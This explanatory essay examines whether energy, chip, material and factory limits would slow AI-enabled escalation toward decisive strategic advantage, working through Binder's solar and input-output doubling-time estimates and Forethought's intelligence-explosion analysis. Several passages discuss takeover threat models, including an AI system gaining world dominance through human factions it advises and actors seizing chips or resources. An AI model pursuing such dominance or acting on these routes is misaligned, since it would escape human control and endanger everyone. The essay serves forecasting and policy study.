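# Whether physical resources limit how fast AI-enabled conflict or dominance can escalate

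## The argument and the kinds of escalation it covers

Advanced AI may shift the balance of power among states, companies and AI systems, but people who study this disagree about how fast. A common reason to expect a slow shift is that electricity, chips, factories and raw materials take time to produce, however capable the AI is. If these limits are tight, a state that falls behind has years to copy the leader, find allies or negotiate, and governments have years to write rules. Looser limits would reduce that time to months, or possibly minutes in a military crisis, where the weapons are already ready to use.

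Some people would rather delay AI through policy than rely on scarcity to slow it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Such a policy would be less urgent if shortages of chips and power caused a similar delay anyway.

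The dispute goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's terms, an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Readers soon tied the idea to the speed of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In the online discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader questioned the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the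 world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Others thought a slow takeoff gave less protection than this. The EA Forum's reading list on the concept (2020) includes Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). By 2024, people were using the idea in arguments about national policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and said that every month of lead would matter. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favour racing for AI mostly avoid Bostrom's term and use phrases like "robust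 military superiority" instead.

Researchers have studied the physical side of this question less than the AI side. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that it is quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would then be to build.

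### Three processes that share a name

"Escalation" covers at least three processes, and scarcity bears on each of them differently.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI systems might speed up their own improvement. In the first, AI writes better software for AI, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In the second, AI designs better chips, and manufacturers then need many months to bring the new design into their plants and produce a stock of chips. In the third, robots build more chip plants, each of which takes years. The software loop needs no added hardware, and Forethought gives roughly even odds that this loop alone could keep progress accelerating, a possibility known as a software intelligence explosion. Those odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

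Build-up is growth in a side's stock of weapons, industry or computing capacity, and it is what people usually have in mind when they appeal to physical limits. Its extreme form is an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots make more of themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought expects this to start later than the gains in AI capability and to run more slowly at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to manufacture millions of them. If build-up is fast anyway, Forethought thinks the nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

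Crisis escalation is the growth of a dispute into serious violence, using forces and systems that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, supposes that everyone can see America will reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then weigh accepting defeat against doing something dramatic, perhaps striking American data centres. Such strikes would require no new factories or mines. *The Leopold Model*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, warns that conflict could turn into all-out war before anyone has a decisive advantage. If events are likely to happen in that order, the violence would come before the build-up that scarcity is supposed to slow.

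The processes also affect one another. More factories mean more energy and chips for AI, and the mere expectation of a gain in AI capability can start a crisis. So a government that knows how fast robots can multiply may still know little about how much time it has.

### The argument in four premises

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gives a well-known version of the physical reply in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but rejects the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days, because it would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments to finish. He thinks more intelligence can add little when the other things it needs are scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* applies the same idea to software,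 arguing that if a million times as many agents worked on better programs, hardware production and energy would soon limit them, and further progress would again require them to advance the whole economy.

Both passages concern the pace of technical progress. To reach a conclusion about dominance or war, someone has to add a good deal. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Gaining more power takes more physical inputs, such as electricity, chips, factories or metals.
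2. An actor can expand those inputs only at a bounded rate.
3. That rate is slow compared with the responses of rivals and institutions.
4. What the actor has already installed is not enough, either to dominate others or to do them catastrophic harm.

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, so evidence about solar panels, chip plants, or officers' behavior in war games has to be matched to the premise it concerns.

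Physical inputs matter less where better software can substitute for more hardware. Researchers measure this with "effective compute", which is computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Forethought guesses, with large uncertainty, that software efficiency could rise about a trillionfold before reaching its limits. Even if the true figure is far smaller, a side could gain a lot of effective compute without buying more chips.

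An actor can increase its inputs by acquiring what others have built, which weakens the premise that its inputs grow at a bounded rate. That premise otherwise looks like the safest, since nothing physical grows infinitely fast. Forethought considers a leading AI company that buys the vast majority of the world's AI chips. Buying everything else would be much harder, because a trillion dollars a year is small next to the world's stock of productive physical capital, worth about $400 trillion. A reader in KatjaGrace's discussion raised theft as another route. Christiano was sceptical, because he thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to someone else's force than to seize the world's. Acquisition can clearly outpace construction for chips, but this is much less clear for industry as a whole.

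Whether growth is slow depends on what it is compared with. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, output would grow about a thousandfold during ten years of treaty negotiations, but a rival able to copy the leader's factories within six months would find the growth manageable. Amodei acknowledges that constraints which are hard in the short run may loosen later as AI is used to find ways around them. A rate of expansion measured from today's industry is therefore a guide to the first few years and perhaps not much beyond.

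In a crisis, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about existing stocks. Readers of KatjaGrace debated this premise using the examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men and no resupply from Europe. One objected that the Spaniards had taken leaders hostage and brought diseases to which they were immune. Another pointed out that local rebels joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would have such help too, and that its rise might look like a world war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. The conquests are poor evidence about AI, but they do show that a small force can win with armies that others have already raised. This is an unanswered objection to the physical-limits argument unless existing forces are somehow out of reach.

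Whether the stock is enough also depends on the goal. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, and may require safety from every present and future attack. Existing nuclear arsenals, for example, could destroy a great deal without giving their owners the ability to rule.

### What kind of limit

A rate limit bounds how fast something can grow, and a level limit bounds how large it can become. Robot production faces a rate limit. It doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Sunlight sets a level limit on solar power. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and solar panels on the ground can never collect more than that, however long people spend installing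 them.

Only a limit on the rate of growth directly slows escalation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* says that progress in both AI software and chips must eventually level off, but this may happen only after a great deal of growth. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. If a rival has already lost after a tenfold expansion, a limit at a hundred-thousandfold does not help it. In one respect a distant limit makes things worse, because growth has more room to accelerate. Limits on the level that growth can reach may matter more at the end of a race. A leader that has reached the limits of technology stops growing, and followers can catch up unless, as Forethought warns, the leader has used its time ahead to seize new resources in space.

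Two other kinds of limit could explain delay instead of physical ones. Institutional limits come from law, command, procurement and politics, and include who may give an order, how long a purchase takes to approve, and what voters or allies will accept. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares the spread of AI to the electrification of factories, which required firms to reorganise, and sees speed limits at every stage from invention to adaptation. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues more generally that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) sees tighter institutional and legal constraints than Amodei does, and therefore expects slower progress. Binder doubts that institutional limits would hold for long. He argues that if one country forgoes automated industry and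 another does not, the second will soon have a vastly larger industrial base, so he expects regulation to slow the build-up but not stop it.

Informational limits concern what actors can know, test and verify. Some come from a lack of data about the physical world. Particle physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their many theories, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Other limits come from the difficulty of judging a new weapon, even one's own. Binder cites Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. A foreign rival trying to estimate a secret lead has even less information.

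The kinds of delay overlap in practice. A new chip plant may take years because it needs tools and permits, and because its engineers must learn by trial how to run it. Someone who knows only the total delay cannot tell how much of it is physical.

### What a lead is worth

A lead in time turns into a lead in capacity at a rate that depends on the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Suppose two sides grow along the same path and the leader is ahead by a time L. If capacity doubles every T, the follower's capacity at time t is C × 2^(t/T), where C is its starting capacity. The leader already stands where the follower will stand after a further time L, at C × 2^((t+L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

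leader's capacity ÷ follower's capacity = 2^(L/T).

Binder uses this relation when he says that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. With a lead of six months the results spread widely:

| Doubling time | Leader's capacity relative to the follower's, six months ahead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.07 times | about 17 years |
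| 1 year | 1.4 times | about 3.3 years |
| 16 days | about 2,700 times | about 53 days |

The five-year figure is a round number for comparison, and the one-year figure is Binder's estimate for automated industry. The 16-day figure comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, an essay in Binder's series, and is a bound on how fast one design of solar power system could reproduce itself. All three rows are illustrations, not forecasts. A forum note introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) fairly objects that Binder's work in general shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely one is.

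If the doubling time is constant, the ratio between the two sides never changes, so the leader in the middle row stays 1.4 times ahead. The ratio rises only if growth speeds up or the leader holds the follower back. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses its title phrase only for a regime of this kind, in which asymmetries widen over time and the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position. Copying lowers the ratio by shortening L. The ratio also measures only capacity. A side with 2,700 times its rival's electricity would still have to turn that electricity into something its rival could not deter or survive.

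## What physics permits: energy, materials and chips

The 16-day doubling time above is Damon Binder's bound for solar power. Binder, whom Forethought interviewed about the work, has a doctorate in physics and researches biosecurity at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The physical-limits argument would be much stronger if he had found that energy supply could double only once a decade rather than in weeks, because every factory and data centre needs energy.

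### Energy payback and the speed of growth

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. In Binder's example, making a panel from raw materials takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel yields 10 MJ a day, so its energy payback time is ten days.

Now suppose an economy owns N of these panels and spends all of their output on making more. They yield 10N megajoules a day, which is enough for 0.1N new panels. The stock of panels can therefore grow by at most 10 percent a day. In general,

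maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time.

The new panels start producing energy too, so the growth compounds, and the shortest possible doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payback time, or about seven days here. No economy that depends on these panels could grow faster, even if nothing else limited it. Real growth would be slower, since people also want energy for other things.

Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year, so by the same rule they could not double in less than about eight months. Binder starts with energy because, in his accounts of present-day industry, it has the longest payback time of any sector. But even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate of today's methods would rise by only about 30 percent, and machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

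### A solar system that lasts one year

There are two ways to shorten the payback time: spend less energy on each kilogram of material, or use fewer kilograms.

The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn raw materials from the ground or air into a finished material. This minimum, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram for most materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Production of other materials is further from the minimum, often for reasons that are hard to overcome. Copper producers have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and every attempt to replace the energy-intensive process for making titanium has failed. Reaching the thermodynamic minimum across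 Binder's whole system would cut the energy needed by a factor of three or four.

Using less material saves much more. Most of the mass in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to outlast its own replication time, so Binder designs every part to last one year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. The film contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared.

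Making the film takes about 4.1 MJ of energy per square metre. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If the panel converts 25 percent of that to electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, it generates the energy used to make the film in a little over one day.

The rest of the system costs more than the panels do. This is Binder's breakdown for a system with batteries that sends its power 1,000 km, using today's energy costs per kilogram:

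| Part | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Share of the payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, with extra to cover losses | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

Distance affects the payback time more than chemistry does. The payback time would be about four days if the factories stood beside the solar field, and 28 days if the power had to travel 3,000 km.

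On long routes, batteries save more than they cost, because without them the line would need about 2.5 times as much conductor to carry the whole midday peak and would then sit idle at night. Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal oxidise again. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, but the ore is almost free. Their catalyst has so far lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year.

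### Adding the factories and the delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every seven days. The payback figure counts the aluminium in the cables but leaves out the smelter that made it. This omission hardly matters in an ordinary economy, because the resources used to build a smelter are spread over decades of output. It would matter more in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because most smelters would be only a few weeks old and would have produced little aluminium.

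Binder works this out for 36 industrial processes. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year carries about 62. It therefore has to run for about 16 days before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy that went into it. He calls this the breakeven time. If the economy grows at rate g, its equipment is on average 1/g old, and the energy cost of each product rises by a factor of 1 + g × breakeven time. Added up over all the processes, this gives

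payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g,

where g is the growth rate per day. Faster growth thus lengthens the payback time that limits it. The two balance when g is about 0.054 a day, which means a payback time of nearly 19 days and a doubling time of 13.

Delays slow growth further, bringing the shortest doubling time to 16 days. Energy used for smelting produces no power until the finished equipment is in the field, and in the meantime it could have gone into something that was already multiplying. Energy used 16 days early could have doubled in that time. Refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until sunrise. Binder expects most plants to take two to three weeks to build. The hottest ones take up to five, because their linings crack if they warm too quickly.

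Binder cautions against taking the precise payback figures too seriously. The AI model Claude helped with the design, sized the plants and estimated their construction times. Binder compared the ten most important processes with their present-day counterparts. Most of his plants were between one and six times lighter, two were heavier, and the transport fleet was 19 times lighter because it would run around the clock. When he used the equipment of today's factories instead, the doubling time (before delays) rose from 13 days to 32.

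The building times look shakier, since nobody builds an aluminium smelter in five weeks today, but the result doesn't depend heavily on them. If every plant took a full year to build, with its energy spent evenly over the year, Binder's formulas would still allow a doubling about every seven weeks. With a twelve-day transport delay on every link in the supply chain, his designs still double within about a month. So the doubling time is better given as "weeks" than as "16 days".

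### What the bound leaves out

Binder has shown that energy alone would not stop a doubling every few weeks, though something else might. His design assumes abundant robot labour. It also assumes that perovskite tandem cells, which no one has yet deployed at scale, would keep working outdoors for a year at close to the efficiency of the best laboratory cells.

The calculation also covers only the power system and the factories that build it. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and silicon chips, which need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He finds these hard to analyse from first principles.

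Binder's own figures give some reason to worry about chips. The silicon switches in the power converters account for about 1 percent of the system's direct energy requirement, but about 11 percent of the extra requirement that comes from factories. The plant that makes them has to run for around 150 days to break even, compared with 16 days for the aluminium cell. Binder also had to give up a better material, silicon carbide, because suitable crystals grow too slowly. AI processors are much more complex than these switches, so a side that wants more compute could have plenty of electricity but too few processors to use it.

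### When materials run out

Materials set a level limit. Binder compares what his system would need at four sizes with the world's reserves, meaning deposits that are worth mining at present. All figures are in millions of tonnes:

| Element | 18 TW (today's level) | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW (all land covered) | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most |
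| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, before the system reached 100 terawatts (100 trillion watts). Binder does not expect either shortage to stop growth, since producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost and designers could probably do without caesium.

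Copper looks like a more serious limit. Binder's table puts the world's known copper resources, a broader category than reserves, at 1,500 million tonnes. The system would need that much at about 1.7 PW, with solar fields covering less than a third of the land, although Binder says copper would become a problem only once they covered most of it. Aluminium could replace some of the copper. The panels also last only a year, so the system would need the same quantities of metal again every year unless recyclers recovered it. Even so, 1.7 PW is almost a hundred times today's energy supply.

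### Why a distant ceiling says little about speed

Growing from 18 TW to 6 PW is an increase of about 333 times, or 8.4 doublings. Reaching that same ceiling takes a little over eight years at one doubling a year, or about four and a half months at one every 16 days.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, write the general relation as t = k/r. Here r is the growth rate, t is the time until demand reaches a limit, and for a ceiling on yearly energy use k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by today's use. The logarithm makes enormous differences between ceilings shrink to modest differences in time:

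| Ceiling | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Time at 15% a year | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's panels on all land | 333 | 8.4 | 39 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 months |
| Forethought's estimate for solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 11.6 | 53 years | 11.6 years | 6.1 months |
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 | 13.1 | 60 years | 13.1 years | 6.9 months |

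The highest ceiling in the table is 26 times the lowest, but at the fastest growth rate it buys only about eleven more weeks.

The table is too favorable to the fast case in one respect, because it assumes that the new industry already matches today's entire energy supply. The industry would start small, and growing from one gigawatt to 18 TW would take another 14 doublings, or more than seven months even at one doubling every 16 days. A rival who noticed the first solar fields would have at least that long to respond.

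Nachtrieb and Smith also consider waste heat, since energy from fusion or fossil fuels eventually warms the planet. They estimate that if energy demand grows by 15 percent a year, the Earth's surface would reach 100°C in 67 years. Heat could become a serious problem well before that. By their formula, about 250 times today's energy use would add roughly 2.5°C, and that is about the level of use at which solar panels would have to cover all land.

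The 67-year figure deserves some caution. The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data-centre electricity demand, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses, even though they project that AI will not use as much electricity as everything else combined until around 2050. They also say that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, whereas Forethought attributes 1 to 1.5 percent to all data centres and only 0.1 to 0.3 percent to AI chips. The growth rate is an assumption, and they acknowledge that higher energy prices, more efficient hardware or a shortage of training data could slow growth. The paper is therefore useful for working out when growth at a given speed would reach a physical limit, but it is not evidence about how fast growth will be.

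### How much room is left in chips and software

In a rough research note from March 2025, Forethought estimates how far chip design, chip production and software could each advance before reaching physical limits, setting aside human constraints such as regulation.

For chip design, the estimate uses the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Ordinary arithmetic erases information. For example, multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit number loses at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten bits per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so their efficiency could improve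 by a factor of about three million.

Most of that is beyond present chip technology, which Epoch AI expects to improve by a factor of only about 200. But the Landauer limit does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, so the ceiling is higher if engineers can make reversible computing work.

Forethought bases its estimate of the number of chips on the energy available to power them. AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow roughly 300,000 times as much power for AI chips, which Forethought rounds to the hundred-thousandfold limit given earlier. Capturing all of the Sun's output would increase the available power about another billionfold.

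The estimate for software is much less certain. Forethought puts the calculation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations, and assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If both end up learning about as much, software could become 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for doing better than a brain, because brains learn from poor data and have to fit inside a skull. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of 12 is the trillionfold figure given earlier. This range is a guess about how far evolution fell short of the most efficient learning possible, and doesn't rest on a physical law like Landauer's. An order of magnitude either way matters much less than the fact that the energy payback time doesn't slow gains that need no new hardware.

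### Biological analogies and costed technologies

Some people cite living things to argue that physical growth could be even faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours. Epoch AI accepts that these examples prove fast doubling is physically possible but considers them weak evidence about AI on their own. Someone arguing for slower growth could cite elephants instead, since larger and more complex organisms generally take longer to reproduce.

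Binder objects more specifically that an economy could not run on anything like algae, because algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large stable structure together or send energy over long distances. He thinks advanced nanotechnology would face much the same costs as his solar power system if it had to store power overnight and move it across a country. If it could do all its work where it collects its energy, he cannot rule out doubling times of several days.

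Epoch AI recommends relying less on analogies and more on analysis of particular technologies. It proposes defining a technology precisely, stating what AI workers are available and how fast they run, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it or what resources they would use. The engineering part of this method has precedents. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that a full list of such attempts might show a worse record.

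Binder's solar calculation was the only public example of the full procedure that Epoch AI could think of, and it carries out about half of that procedure. Binder chooses one technology and costs it down to the staples. But his main assumption about AI is that robot labour is abundant, and he does not say how many robots there are or how quickly they work. He also does not vary these assumptions to see how the answer changes, which Epoch AI would like future studies to do.

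He also doesn't estimate how long the technology would take to develop. His design allows for decades of engineering advances, and the 16-day doublings begin only once the perovskite film lasts a year, the battery catalyst survives and the robots work. AI might shorten those decades a great deal, but a government estimating how long it has to respond would need to include the development time before the first doubling.

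## What industrial accounts imply about automated production

Binder's solar energy system depends on films and catalysts that nobody has yet made to last a year. But his estimate for the economy as a whole, a doubling about once a year, assumes the manufacturing methods that American industry used in 2017. The only change is that robots and AI do all the work that people do now.

### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

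An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, cover the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government now surveys businesses every five years to update its tables, and also publishes figures on the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

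Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be there to work in them. If machines could do the work, an economy could use all its output to expand production. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate how fast such an economy could grow.

Suppose a toy economy has 100 machines, half in steel mills and half in workshops. Each machine in a mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year, and each new machine takes 10 tonnes of steel. The mills then produce 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, and the workshops use all of it to build 100 new machines.

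The stock of machines therefore grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. This growth compounds, as it does with the solar panels, so the stock doubles in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. No other split gives faster growth. With 60 machines in the workshops and 40 in the mills, there would be enough steel for only 80 new machines a year. With 40 in the workshops and 60 in the mills, there would be plenty of steel, but the workshops could build only 80 machines a year.

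With hundreds of industries the sums are longer, but the balance is the same:

output = inputs used up + worn-out equipment replaced + growth rate × equipment needed,

or x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacements and B the equipment needed. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some fixed mix of industries satisfies the equation, so that they can all grow at the same pace. In the toy economy, g is 1 and the mix is 10 tonnes of steel for every machine.

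### A doubling about once a year

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of essays, does this calculation for the United States. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder uses the 398 for which he can match a product to the industry that makes it. He adds two more, robots and computing, to replace human labour. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and can do the thinking of about 130 workers.

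The answer depends on how hard the factories work and what else Binder includes:

| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Plants keep today's hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Around the clock, with costlier mining and fuel, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Around the clock, without offices and other things only human workers need | 1.15 | 7 months |
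| The same, with solar electricity in place of fossil fuels | 0.48 | 17 months |

Binder's headline doubling time of about a year is a round figure for results like those in the first three rows. If plants kept today's hours, the extra costs and delays in the third row would bring the doubling time to about a year and a half.

The last two rows come from his work on solar power. Like the second and third rows, they assume "emergency utilisation", meaning every plant runs day and night as in a wartime mobilisation. The 1.15 is higher than the headline figure because it also leaves out construction delays and the offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems that an automated firm wouldn't need. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the delays back and gets 0.88 a year, a doubling every nine and a half months.

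The 0.48 shows how much of the speed comes from fossil fuels. Part 1 has similar results. With today's solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the maximum growth rate is 0.37 a year, for a doubling time just under two years. That rate is probably too high, since Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough. With nuclear power, which doesn't need the batteries, the maximum is 0.48 a year.

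An economy that began with fossil fuels would have to make this switch fairly soon. Binder estimates that duplicating today's global capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Metals are a smaller problem. Poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, because mining is a small part of the economy.

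### Which industries set the pace

Binder also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. With present methods, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at about 40 days. Electricity generation and machine tools each take about a month, steel takes 18 days and computing takes 10.

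Any one of these industries alone could grow many times faster than 1.15 a year. The whole economy grows more slowly because each industry also needs the products of all the others, so free energy would raise the maximum rate only to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months. With solar power, the payback time of electricity generation rises to about 1.6 years, which alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. Energy is therefore the main obstacle only for an economy that has given up fossil fuels but still builds solar panels the way we do today.

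The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder's summary suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, but in his table in Part 1 it cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. A tenfold error would not be surprising, because humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. Binder expects both costs to fall. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he doubts this would last long.

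All these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything. One that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. Binder thinks competition would push countries to reinvest more than half. If two equally large countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one consumed half its output, the other would be a little over twice its size after two years.

That example gives both countries the same maximum rate, which seems roughly right for rich countries. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, assuming free labour and using less detailed tables. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the rates run from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States in the middle at 0.54. So a lead would depend mostly on who starts first and who reinvests more. Binder could not find reliable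 data for China, which leaves a large gap in this evidence, but he expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought reached a similar figure by simpler methods. It divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Forethought guesses this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from people who move into manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories can copy themselves. In the third, very small machines do the building, and doublings might take days or weeks.

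The one-year figure applies to the start of the second stage. Forethought's first method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. Forethought says US manufacturing produced "$2.6bn" of value in 2022 with "$5.4bn" of physical capital, so a copy would take about two years.

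Those figures should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.67 trillion. The capital figure is harder to check, but the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives $33.7 trillion for all private non-residential capital at the end of that year. Manufacturers could plausibly own $5.4 trillion of that, while $5.4 billion would be about one part in 6,000. Since both figures are wrong by the same factor, the two-year result does not change.

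Forethought then shortens two years to "1 year or less", mainly because it thinks superhuman AI management could speed up production two to four times. This is the weakest step. Binder looked at the same question in Part 3. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than an average plant, but only about a third of that difference seems to come from things AI could fix, such as poor management. Forethought also assumes AI will outperform every existing plant, and there is no data on that yet. However, its method leaves out what the new factories would themselves produce. With compounding, a two-year payback means a doubling in about 17 months.

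The second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its own cost. Binder and Forethought start from different figures:

| | Value of a year's work | Cost of the robot | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | $260,000 (8,760 hours at $30) | $30,000 | 6 weeks |
| Forethought | $240,000 (six times a $40,000 wage) | $100,000 | 5 months |

Neither payback time is a doubling time for the economy, because a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it. Owners expect to spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and each robot would have to cover a much larger share. Forethought therefore raises its estimate from five months to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part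 of the price. It puts less weight on this method than on the first.

Several calculations have thus given a doubling time of about a year, but they are not independent, since Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting its first method. Forethought's final estimate is also looser than its initial one. It says the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

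### Getting there from today's economy

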